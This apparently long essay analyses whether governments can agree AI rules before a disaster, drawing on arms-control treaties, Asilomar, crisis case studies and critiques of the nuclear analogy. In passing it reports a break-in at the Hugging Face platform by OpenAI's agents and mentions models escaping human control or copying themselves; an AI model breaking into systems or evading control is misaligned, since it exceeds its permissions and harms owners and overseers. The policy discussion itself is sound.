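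The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty gave up very little. Nobody was mining Antarctica, and a military base there would have been costly to supply and far from anything worth attacking. In exchange they got unusually strong inspection rights. All stations, installations and equipment are "open at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The Soviet Union accepted this while it was resisting inspectors on its own territory, presumably because it had much less to hide in Antarctica.

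The second case is the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* describes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as a "nonarmament" treaty modelled partly on the Antarctic one. Article IV bars countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit and from building military bases on the Moon, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. No country had done either when the treaty was agreed. But the negotiators already had some harm to consider, because an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific had damaged several satellites in 1962. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* traces the ban to a 1963 UN resolution that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

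Both superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because they had long-range missiles on the ground, which were more accurate than a bomb in orbit and easier to control. The treaty does not stop a missile from passing through space on its way to a city, and it provides no way to inspect a satellite. The United States had proposed international checks on space launches in 1957, as FAS's *Outer Space Treaty* recounts, but the Soviet Union was testing its first long-range missile and did not accept. Ten years later the two countries agreed to the treaty without such checks. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, and other countries could not send inspectors to check.

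The Seabed Treaty of 1971 also set a rule in advance. It prohibits nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast, an area "hitherto free of them" according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. Negotiators needed more than two years, and the UN General Assembly then approved their draft by 104 votes to 2, according to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union had disagreed over how to check compliance, but they settled on a right to observe each other's seabed activities without interfering, followed by consultation and possibly an inspection if doubts remained.

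Giving up nuclear weapons on the sea floor was probably one of the easiest concessions in arms control, because the superpowers already hid nuclear missiles under the sea in submarines, which can move. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* notes that the submarines get round the aim of a sea floor free of nuclear weapons. The treaty did keep such weapons from being placed there, but it probably made little difference to the danger of nuclear war.

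In 1995, when armies were about to acquire laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, governments agreed a protocol prohibiting their use. Soldiers had already suffered eye injuries from lasers, but no army had used such weapons on a large scale. The United States was developing portable systems and a Chinese company was offering one for sale, so governments gave up somewhat more than they had with the ban on seabed bombs. Even so, armies had other ways to disable an enemy, and the protocol lets them keep lasers that measure distance, guide weapons or dazzle people temporarily. It has no inspection system.

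Governments agreed this protocol on blinding lasers under the same UN convention they have since used to discuss autonomous weapons. Few armies wanted blinding lasers, but many want autonomous weapons. Chesterman observes that governments have tended to become less willing to accept even voluntary limits on autonomous weapons as their ability to use them has grown.

### Asilomar

The fifth case is genetic engineering research, which turned out to be extremely valuable. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

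Nobody had fallen ill, so the harm was hypothetical. The meeting ended the pause for most experiments. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them, and scientists put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as fears faded. The scientists had done roughly what Collingridge would recommend five years after the meeting.

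The researchers lost some months and some convenience but kept the technology, which soon produced human insulin and a large industry. Compliance rested mostly on money and reputation, since researchers could lose the public grants they depended on and many of them knew each other. Private companies were under much less pressure, though many followed the rules anyway.

Parson warns against drawing too much from the good outcome. Experts at the time disagreed about whether the danger was real, and nobody could reliably estimate its probability. The scientists may have managed a serious risk well, there may have been no serious risk to manage, or they may have taken a terrible risk and been lucky.

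### What AI companies and governments would have to give up

In the four treaties, governments renounced things they barely wanted, and in three of them they accepted weak checks or none. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to ban frontier AI outright. A ban would require a far larger sacrifice than any of these treaties did, because companies already earn money from frontier AI, people use it in hospitals and offices, and the American and Chinese governments think their future power depends on it.

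Some uses of AI are much easier to give up. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and they did not agree to inspections. The Global Call gives other examples of possible limits, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can switch off. Hardly any customers ask for these features. The ban would also cover systems that significantly improve themselves without authorisation. Companies could lose more from that part, because they hope to use AI to build better AI.

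Governments may sign rules that demand little of them and leave most of the risk in place, as they did on the seabed. The attackers Cooper had in mind would misuse abilities that other people value. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a company repair them or a gang break in. No government will give up that ability altogether, but it could accept conditions on it, as biologists did for their research at Asilomar. These could include stricter testing, security and control over access as models become more capable.

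AI companies are less likely than the biologists to police themselves, because they compete for enormous sums and do not depend on a public body for grants. But Chesterman points out that a few firms in a few countries control the computing power, cloud services and models on which frontier AI depends. The governments of those countries, above all the United States, could therefore impose conditions early. Chesterman and Hall would allow a coalition to start without those governments, but it could not impose such conditions.

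The United States has taken a small step in this direction. After worries about cyber-attacks, the Trump administration arranged for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Chesterman. Companies take part voluntarily, and the government keeps its testing process secret. This might well stop a dangerous release, but it gives Beijing no reason to accept similar conditions, because Chinese officials cannot see what the Americans test or what happens when a model fails.

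## The case that a crisis must come first

Four months before its magazine carried Cooper's essay, Chatham House published a paper with a gloomier view of governments than hers. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Krasodomski and three colleagues at the institute argued that binding global rules for AI may become possible only when inaction harms governments and companies too much to ignore. They thought it would probably take a crisis to reach that point. The crisis might be AI failures that freeze a financial market, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, or the discovery that a model is less under human control than everyone had assumed.

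The researchers write that crises are not desirable. They also admit that past crises often led to rules, but not reliably to good ones. Most of their paper is about how to prepare, so that governments have something sensible to adopt when a crisis comes.

Like Cooper, the researchers think governments tend to act after a disaster. She treats this as a bad habit that governments could break, but they think it follows from the incentives of governments and companies, so an appeal from a foreign minister is unlikely to change it.

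### Why they expect a deadlock

The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them on its own, so it has little reason to accept treaty limits. China, in the researchers' view, cannot let outsiders examine confidential training methods or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Both countries also hope to be first to build AI so capable that the other could never catch up. Smaller countries worry more about getting access to the technology than about restraining it. The UN cannot overrule its members, and its practice of working by consensus tends to weaken its texts.

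Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Chatham House compares an industry estimate of $527 billion for the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to enforce its AI Act. That estimate was too low, because by October Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to about $740 billion, according to Fortune. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which the researchers say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

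The last barrier they cite is disagreement about facts. Trust in governments, scientists and the press has fallen, and AI companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. Governments that cannot agree on whose evidence to trust will struggle to agree on how dangerous a system is, let alone whether someone has broken a rule about it.

A crisis would help with some of these problems much more than others. Within days, it could change what Washington and Beijing want, but it would not give a regulator the engineers it needs. It might well make the disagreement about facts worse, because every government would have a reason to blame someone else. China would also still object to opening its models to inspection, particularly if the crisis had just shown how valuable such models are.

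### Three crises

The researchers read the existing literature, interviewed experts and studied three crises from other fields. They chose crises that differed in their global impact and in how governments responded.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their example of a crisis that led to successful reform. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time. After central banks and finance ministries rescued the banks, the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators agreed the Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital against losses. Regulators also began to score the world's largest banks and supervise those above a threshold more strictly. According to Chatham House, the response worked because the harm was shared, experts understood how it had spread, and the institutions already existed.

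In April 2009 Gordon Brown hosted the London summit where G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. This is better evidence of British convening power than Bletchley, because the board still exists and its members act on its standards. But the leaders met after a crash, and they built the board out of an older forum that rich countries had set up in 1999 after a financial crisis in Asia. Even then, regulators didn't publish Basel III until more than two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and they gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. Poorer countries also suffered from the crash but had little say in the new rules.

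The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that spread in May 2017, locked people's files and demanded payment in bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In England it disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run public hospitals and other health services, forced hospitals to cancel appointments and cost the National Health Service £92 million. By the first evening an independent researcher had stopped it by buying a web domain. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

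After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Very little changed internationally, which the researchers blame on the lack of any institution with authority over such attacks. They credit WannaCry with making it clearer that states should leave hospitals and other critical infrastructure alone. But UN experts had already written such norms in 2015, two years before hackers linked to North Korea released WannaCry. The attack may have given people a vivid example of the norm, but it also showed that a norm gives little protection when nobody enforces it.

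COVID-19 did far more harm than the other two. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The researchers conclude that the pandemic produced "little or no durable international architecture". Governments argued about the origin of the virus, competed for vaccines and ignored the World Health Organization, which had no power to compel them. The Pandemic Agreement they adopted in 2025 omits much of the important guidance or makes it non-binding. The researchers' conclusion is slightly harsh, since governments also tightened the existing International Health Regulations in 2024, but those changes were small relative to the number of deaths.

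The history of those regulations supports the researchers better than COVID-19 does. The World Health Organization had been revising them since 1995 without much urgency. In 2003 the SARS virus killed fewer than 800 people, and two years later governments adopted a binding new version that obliged them to report dangerous outbreaks quickly. SARS led to binding rules because a revision was already under way, whereas COVID-19 led to weaker changes despite being a vastly larger crisis. The size of a disaster seems to matter less than what governments have ready when it comes, although Cooper's phrase "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" suggests that it has to be enormous to move them.

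### What decides whether a crisis leads to rules

Chatham House names four conditions for a crisis to lead to reform. People must see the incident as a shared threat rather than one company's mistake. Someone whose authority others accept must be able to decide quickly. Laws, forums or emergency procedures must already exist, because crises speed up such channels but rarely create them. And enough powerful people must gain from the reform to sustain it after the alarm fades.

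Given these conditions, the researchers think an infrastructure or economic failure that hurts all the major powers equally would have the best chance of producing broad rules. Most of the attackers Cooper described would harm some powers more than others. If a hostile state used AI against Britain, Britain alone would suffer the harm, and the two governments would dispute who was responsible.

The researchers also cite Chernobyl as a crisis that forced cooperation, though they do not study it in detail. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. On 26 September, two conventions opened for signature, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on sending help. The IAEA had already issued guidelines, and it gave governments a place to negotiate the conventions.

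Neither convention contains rules for building or running a reactor. Governments adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. Switzerland proposed a stricter version after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. If AI followed this pattern, a disaster might quickly lead to a duty to warn other countries about dangerous incidents, but rules on what companies may build could take most of a decade.

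In political science, a "focusing event" is a rare, highly visible shock that draws attention to a problem. The researchers rely partly on a 1998 article by Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist who compared the politics that followed different kinds of disaster. His definition covers events that do harm and events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later. He found that attention alone achieves little. After American earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for measures to reduce the damage from future ones. There was no comparable group of experts for hurricanes, so politicians talked mostly about relief.

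Oil spills show how a focusing event can break a deadlock. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law the following year. Environmental groups and legislators already knew what they wanted, and the spill weakened their opponents. AI also has plenty of organised experts and campaigners, which is encouraging. But Birkland's evidence comes from American domestic politics, where one legislature can bind everyone, and no legislature can bind both the United States and China.

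### The missing cases

The researchers were right to include a crisis that did not lead to good rules, because comparing it with the others can help explain why some crises lead to rules and others do not. But all three of their cases are crises, so they cannot show that governments need a crisis first. Testing that would also require cases where governments agreed rules without a crisis, and cases where there was neither a crisis nor an agreement.

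The Antarctic Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers refute the broadest version of the claim, that governments never act before a crisis. A comparison with these agreements might still have helped the researchers, because governments gave up little in either case. Most of the evidence would then fit a narrower claim, that governments can agree in advance to rules that require little sacrifice, but usually need a shock before they accept rules that require a lot, as binding limits on frontier AI would.

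Three cases are also too few to show whether all four conditions are necessary or whether one of them accounts for most of the effect. Chatham House changes the list slightly when it explains the success of 2008, replacing shared framing and aligned incentives with equal harm and a clear understanding of the causes. These ideas are related, but a government trying to predict the effect of an AI crisis would need to know which list to use.

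It is also much easier to say whether a crisis met the conditions once its outcome is known. In March 2020 COVID-19 was closing businesses and filling hospitals in nearly every major economy, and an observer could reasonably have called it a shared threat that would bring governments together. If they had then signed a strong treaty, people would probably have cited the worldwide harm as the reason.

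### A treaty in the drawer

The recommendations are more convincing than the theory, because most of them would be useful whether or not a crisis has to come first. Chatham House wants governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready. Each draft would fix the treaty's scope and main obligations, and the rest would come in parts that negotiators could combine to suit the crisis. The drafts would also contain red lines, which are risks that governments agree in advance to treat as unacceptable. If somebody crossed one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, governments would start an agreed procedure, such as reporting the threat to each other.

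AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test models, would get formal powers and money to respond to emergencies. At present most of them advise and do research. Governments would also write emergency laws that, under defined conditions, let officials demand data from companies and temporarily restrict what an AI system does, with courts and public reporting to prevent abuse. The researchers also propose private lines of communication between rival governments, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and teams of technical experts from allied countries to investigate incidents together.

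Some of this would prevent disasters as well as help governments respond to them. The researchers want developers to build in "circuit breakers", which would block outputs such as how to overcome the last technical obstacle to a chemical attack, and "kill switches", which would shut down or pause a system. A government that required both today would be making the kind of preventive rules Cooper asked for, though she never specified any.

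The plan for ready-made treaties is much closer to Cooper's than the researchers' pessimism suggests. They say a draft is useful only if states already "align on key obligations", technical language, how to carry out the treaty and, in general terms, how to enforce it. Settling all that is most of the work of negotiating a treaty. If the United States and China can do it now, the deadlock is less severe than the researchers believe. Otherwise, only friendly countries will have helped to write the draft.

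The researchers answer that governments find it easier to discuss a text when nobody is asking them to sign it. The researchers would leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later. This is sensible, and diplomats often work that way, but the parts most likely to cause a quarrel would still be unfinished when the crisis arrived.

Their main example of a ready text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A draft had existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it. The amendment was meant to limit global warming, not to protect the ozone layer as Chatham House says, since these chemicals hardly affect ozone. More importantly, no sudden disaster made governments adopt it. They talked informally for years, and manufacturers developed substitutes.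 The example therefore supports drafting a text early, but it is rather poor evidence for waiting for a crisis.

Britain could adopt several of these recommendations alone, including the emergency law and a stronger role for its own AI Security Institute. Cooper wanted the leading AI powers to promise to follow common principles before anything goes wrong, which the recommendations do not provide. A government could follow all of the researchers' advice and still have no obligation to keep a dangerous model off the market. It could even use the advice as an excuse for inaction, telling critics that it had a plan for what to do after a crisis. The researchers reject that attitude, and Krasodomski has since urged Britain to seek guardrails through its G20 presidency without waiting for a crisis.

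### Even an AI Hiroshima

In August, Garton Ash praised the Chatham House paper for its realism but called its forecast "too optimistic". He was more than 90 per cent sure that AI would cause some kind of disaster. He feared that even an AI Hiroshima would not unite people enough to deal with the danger.

Garton Ash thought a deliberate slowdown was obviously right, but he doubted that competition would allow it. Companies compete for profit and so have a motive to keep building, and the United States and China compete for power. He had recent incidents in mind, including a July break-in at the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI's agents. More than a thousand people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a letter asking for a slowdown.

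In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) had called the same two races "barely controlled" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He thought only money and physical limits were holding either back, and he saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI.

Commercial competition is the easier of the two to overcome. Banks competed fiercely before 2008 and still do, but they now hold more capital because regulators required it of all of them. A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone has less to fear from a law that also slows its rivals, which may be why so many people in the industry signed the letter. After a disaster, the American government could impose such a law on American companies without other countries' agreement.

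No government can do the same for the United States and China together. In July Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes the remark in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) and finds such talk worrying because the risks are so extreme. A leader who believes what Trump said might respond to an AI disaster by trying harder to win, as governments did after Hiroshima.

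Garton Ash's forecast is compatible with the four conditions in the Chatham House paper. He is in effect predicting that an AI disaster will not meet them, because the main rivals will see an advantage to defend when they should see a common threat. He could well be right about an attack by one power on another. He seems too pessimistic about an accident that hurts both, such as a failure that spreads through banks in New York and Shanghai on the same day. The two governments might still distrust each other, but neither would gain from a repeat.

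Like the nuclear history, his argument is a warning against waiting for a disaster and counting on good rules afterwards.

### Rules made in a hurry

A crisis could also produce agreement too easily. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) criticized the campaign to slow AI down. He wrote in September that once everyone starts talking about an issue, the chance of a rational decision usually falls to zero. Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and for common safety standards among democracies, and Ferguson took the sudden, nearly universal agreement as another bad sign.

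This is much too strong as a general rule. Democracies rarely pass major laws on subjects that nobody is talking about, and the 1986 conventions were sensible even though everyone was talking about Chernobyl. OpenAI's leaders had proposed inspections and audits in 2023, so outside checks on AI companies were not invented in a panic either. But Ferguson has a point about speed. Frightened people are likely to accept whatever proposal is at hand, and they may not look closely at who wrote it.

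The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to binding global rules faster than almost any other event. Seventeen days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, with the United States, China and Russia all in favour. It required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists shelter and freeze their assets. This is probably the best evidence that rivals can agree quickly after a shock, and it fits the theory well, because all three governments felt threatened by terrorism themselves. But the resolution did not define terrorism, so governments could decide whom it covered, and some used their new laws against political opponents and journalists.

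A hurried AI rule could go wrong in a similar way. If it required governments to stop "dangerous" AI without defining the term, some would use it against software that helps dissidents, and others against foreign competitors. After a disaster involving a freely available model, governments might ban all such models and leave the market to the largest companies. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, raised a related concern in September about a warning from Anthropic. He thought people should take the warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

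Drafting in advance is the best protection against this. Officials who have months to define a dangerous model can consult engineers, hear objections and notice which companies would benefit, while those with seventeen days will mostly use a definition somebody has already written.

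## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

Some writers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI, though both people who want rules early and people who expect a crisis first use it as one. On 29 September 2026 Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, wrote that the comparison was misdirecting American policy. She thought earlier critics had neglected three parts of it: who commands the technology, how safety works, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project.

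Two days earlier, Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, had rejected the idea that rivalry over AI will settle into a negotiated balance like that of the Cold War. An article in Foreign Affairs the same year had objected that AI companies release their products to the public. In June 2025, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued in AI Frontiers that AI is too general, too easy to copy and too gradual in its effects on power for nuclear-style controls.

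These critics were mostly arguing with people who want a Manhattan Project or an IAEA for AI, and Cooper had asked for neither. But she did use nuclear history to say that agreement had come too late, and she praised the accords for letting countries have nuclear power while containing nuclear weapons. The differences between AI and the bomb weaken her praise for the accords much more than her point about lateness.

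### Companies in place of governments

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in frontier AI, where the head of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can release a model that other people might later misuse, harming millions. She thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful here because it shows how dangerous it is to give one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the present arrangement.

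The comparison is less helpful to anyone planning a treaty. Governments owned every atomic bomb, so Truman and Stalin could have carried out whatever they signed. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that signs an AI agreement therefore has to make companies follow it, which usually requires a law.

Governments have made treaties that cover private companies before. Under the Outer Space Treaty, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers a large private industry, whose plants have to accept international inspectors. Private ownership makes an agreement slower to negotiate and carry out, which is a reason to start earlier.

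LaRoche and Panda (2026), nuclear policy specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, disagree with Cooper about where to start. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. This is a fair criticism of Cooper, whose government preferred to regulate AI only when people deploy or use it. But governments can also make domestic rules before a disaster, so someone could accept this criticism and still agree with her about timing.

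### One technology with many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and governments care about nuclear technology mainly because it can be used to make weapons. AI has uses in almost every industry. Horowitz and Kahn stress that AI is not itself a weapon, although armies are building it into weapons.

Nuclear treaty negotiators could separate peaceful uses from military ones. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States relies on this distinction in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. They find no such distinction in AI. The same system that helps a chemist discover a medicine could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

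Critics of the comparison exaggerate how sharp the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology. France extracts plutonium from used fuel for use in civilian reactors, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is what the long dispute over Iran's programme has been about. Still, nuclear inspectors know which processes to watch. Officials watching for dangerous uses of a general-purpose AI model would have to look at what millions of people were asking it to do.

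This is a serious problem for Cooper's praise of the nuclear accords. Under the NPT, countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear technology. A general-purpose AI model doesn't allow quite the same exchange, because a country that received the model could also use it for harm. A company can partly separate the uses by keeping the model on its own servers and refusing dangerous requests, but the other country then depends on that company. Smaller countries already worry about access to AI and may not accept such a bargain.

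Cooper's point about timing still holds without the nuclear comparison. Horowitz and Kahn would model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. American companies did not have to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it until 1938, the year after a drug mixed with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. But more than fifty countries met in Chicago in 1944 to write rules for civil aviation because they expected it to grow after the war, without any particular crash forcing them to. Cooper could have used the history of medicines as her warning, instead of the bomb, and aviation as the example to follow.

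### Release to the public

The Foreign Affairs article, in a passage Gibbons quotes, says that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Nuclear powers have shared bombs with a few allies under guard, but no government has sold one to the public. AI companies sell access to their best models, and some let anyone download theirs. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove a downloaded model's safety features by training it further on dangerous data. They wrote in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download.

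AI also has no equivalent of uranium or plutonium, as Horowitz and Kahn point out. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works because its members control something nobody can do without. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken restricted chips to China, Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse chips. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about controlling chips, because chips are physical objects and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

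These differences strengthen Cooper's argument about timing. After Hiroshima the bombs stayed in a few guarded arsenals, so governments that had missed the chance to act early could still make useful rules in 1963 and 1968. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. If a disaster showed that one was dangerous, copies might already be on thousands of computers, and a new treaty would do much more to control the next model than that one. Horowitz and Kahn, who oppose a nuclear-style system, say export controls give a country only "a window of time" before its competitors catch up, which is a reason to use that time well.

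Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can limit what countries do with a technology even when they cannot contain it, so its spread does not make rules useless. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal companies' intellectual property. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships that came close to each other, without either navy giving up its ships.

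After the 2015 promise, security companies saw fewer Chinese thefts for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A promise between governments also doesn't bind the extremists and criminals on Cooper's list of attackers. To keep a dangerous model away from them, governments would need rules that apply before a company releases it.

### No obvious place to stop

Even one crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn therefore call the value of nuclear weapons binary, meaning that having them at all matters most. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other's cities, and extra warheads added little to that ability. The value of AI, by contrast, rises with its performance, so a country with a good system can still gain a lot from a better one. Klyman and Piliero likewise say that one of the differences between AI and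 the bomb is that AI's advantages "don't plateau".

Moratto also addresses this subject. *Infinite Friction* (2026), the version of the essay published by Watts Up With That?, says in its summary that stability will not come from "a static balance of power" negotiated like the nuclear doctrines of the past. Limits on AI would be harder to keep meaningful than limits on warheads. The warheads that New START capped could do about as much damage in 2026 as in 2010, but a limit on training compute would weaken as developers learned to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer who stayed within a fixed limit could build a model that would have required eight times as much compute at the start.

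This difference threatens Cooper's plan more than the others do, but it doesn't weaken her reasons for wanting one. American and Soviet leaders accepted limits once neither side could hope for a large, lasting lead. If AI rivals can always hope for such a lead, they may refuse limits both before and after a disaster, so people who are counting on a crisis to bring agreement may be wrong too.

The subtitle of Moratto's essay says that stability will come only from control "of the continuum". This may mean that one country should stay ahead at every stage. The United States tried something similar with the bomb after 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own within four years.

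Horowitz and Kahn allow for an exception if superintelligence gives whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, which would make the value of AI binary after all. They call this idea ambiguous and unproven. But Browne and many others who compare AI with nuclear weapons fear superintelligence most, and if it would give its first builder such an advantage, the comparison is closest in the most dangerous case.

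### Nuclear winter as a closer parallel

Some critics would keep a nuclear comparison but draw it from a different part of nuclear history. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, summarises a 2024 article that compares AI to nuclear winter. In the 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for months and ruin harvests in countries far from the war. People would starve because of a chain of effects that nobody could predict exactly. The article describes AI as a similar disruption to global systems, citing disinformation, political polarisation and a flood of fake media that makes people doubt what they see.

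Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima the same day, so nobody had to investigate what had happened or who was responsible. An AI disaster might be much less clear. If a new virus spread or a power grid failed, governments could argue for years about whether an AI system had contributed. If the harm came from a gradual loss of trust in elections and news, it might not have a specific date.

Cooper's phrase "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" suggests an event that every government would recognise. There may never be one, which weakens her image but strengthens the case against waiting, because harm could accumulate while governments wait for an unmistakable signal. People who expect a crisis to force governments to agree face a similar problem, since many harmful developments would never look like a crisis.

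Leaded petrol shows how long governments can wait when harm is spread thinly. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. The following year, several workers who made the additive died. Some cities and states temporarily banned the fuel, but a government committee found no good reason to prohibit it. Leaded petrol poisoned the general public slowly, and the harm was hard to trace to any one source. American regulators began reducing the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

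Slow harm does not always justify making rules in advance. If chatbots make people slightly lonelier each year, a government can measure the change, try a rule and revise it. That is often better than guessing, if the damage is reversible and somebody is measuring it. Most of the examples in the Stanford summary are closer to the loneliness example than to nuclear winter, in which the damage would already be under way when the sky darkened.

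Nuclear winter is also a somewhat encouraging precedent for Cooper. It has never happened, and scientists still disagree about how severe it would be, but Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the scientists' models had been "a great stimulus" to act. He had many other reasons to seek arms control, including the cost of the arms race, so it is hard to know how much the models contributed. Still, the warning reached a leader who could act on it before a disaster happened.

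### Secrecy and racing

The nuclear comparison can give officials bad ideas even if it is accurate in some respects. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post by the US Department of Energy: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Officials who think this way may well believe that limits would hold their country back and that openness would help the enemy.

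ZNetwork's *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the original project shows how secrecy "breeds fear, corrodes public trust, and undermines democratic institutions". The Common Dreams version of the essay calls it an illusion that safety lies in outpacing rivals, and recalls that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. Bohr's experience supports this, since he could not argue publicly for an agreement.

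The wartime race also rested on a mistake. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) explained, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after advisers had estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. The American project had no German bomb to deter, and it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. American officials could not have known in 1942 about Hitler's decision, and their own was understandable given what they feared. The case still shows that a country can race to build a weapon after its rival has largely stopped trying.

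Cooper was trying to prevent a race, but her listeners might draw a different lesson from nuclear history. An official who hears that AI is like the bomb might reasonably conclude that his country must have it too, as Attlee's ministers concluded about the bomb in 1947. CISAC similarly warns that treating AI as a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous.

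Gibbons, too, wants the American government to have more space and time to deal with the dangers of frontier AI. She rejects the Manhattan Project as a model because it steers policy away from those dangers. In her aim, she is closer to Cooper than to the officials who promise to win.

### Whether the choice of analogy matters

All this assumes that analogies influence decisions. *AI is Like…* (2023), a survey by Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI, includes 55 analogies for AI, among them a tool, a brain, an alien and a weapon. Maas described five ways an analogy can affect policy: by influencing what engineers build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame their options, and how lawmakers and judges treat the technology. For example, officials will probably ask who pays when AI fails if they think of it as a consumer product,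 and who else has it if they think of it as a weapon.

Maas drew on legal scholarship and on cases such as the early internet, where people argued over whether "cyberspace" was a place with its own rules. Such cases show that lawyers and officials reasoned by analogy, but not how differently they would have decided with another analogy.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong came closer to showing this in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. President Johnson and his advisers often compared Vietnam to the Korean War, in which the United States had saved South Korea but provoked China into joining the fighting. Khong argued that the comparison helps explain why Johnson sent troops but rejected the heavier bombing that some generals wanted. If he is right, the analogy influenced how Johnson fought the war as well as how he defended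 it, and helped lead him into a disaster.

Experiments give weaker support. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how to reduce crime in an imaginary city. When the description called crime a beast, nearly three-quarters proposed more policing and punishment. When it called crime a virus, only a little over half did, and more people suggested social reforms. But Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran similar experiments and found no effect from the metaphor.

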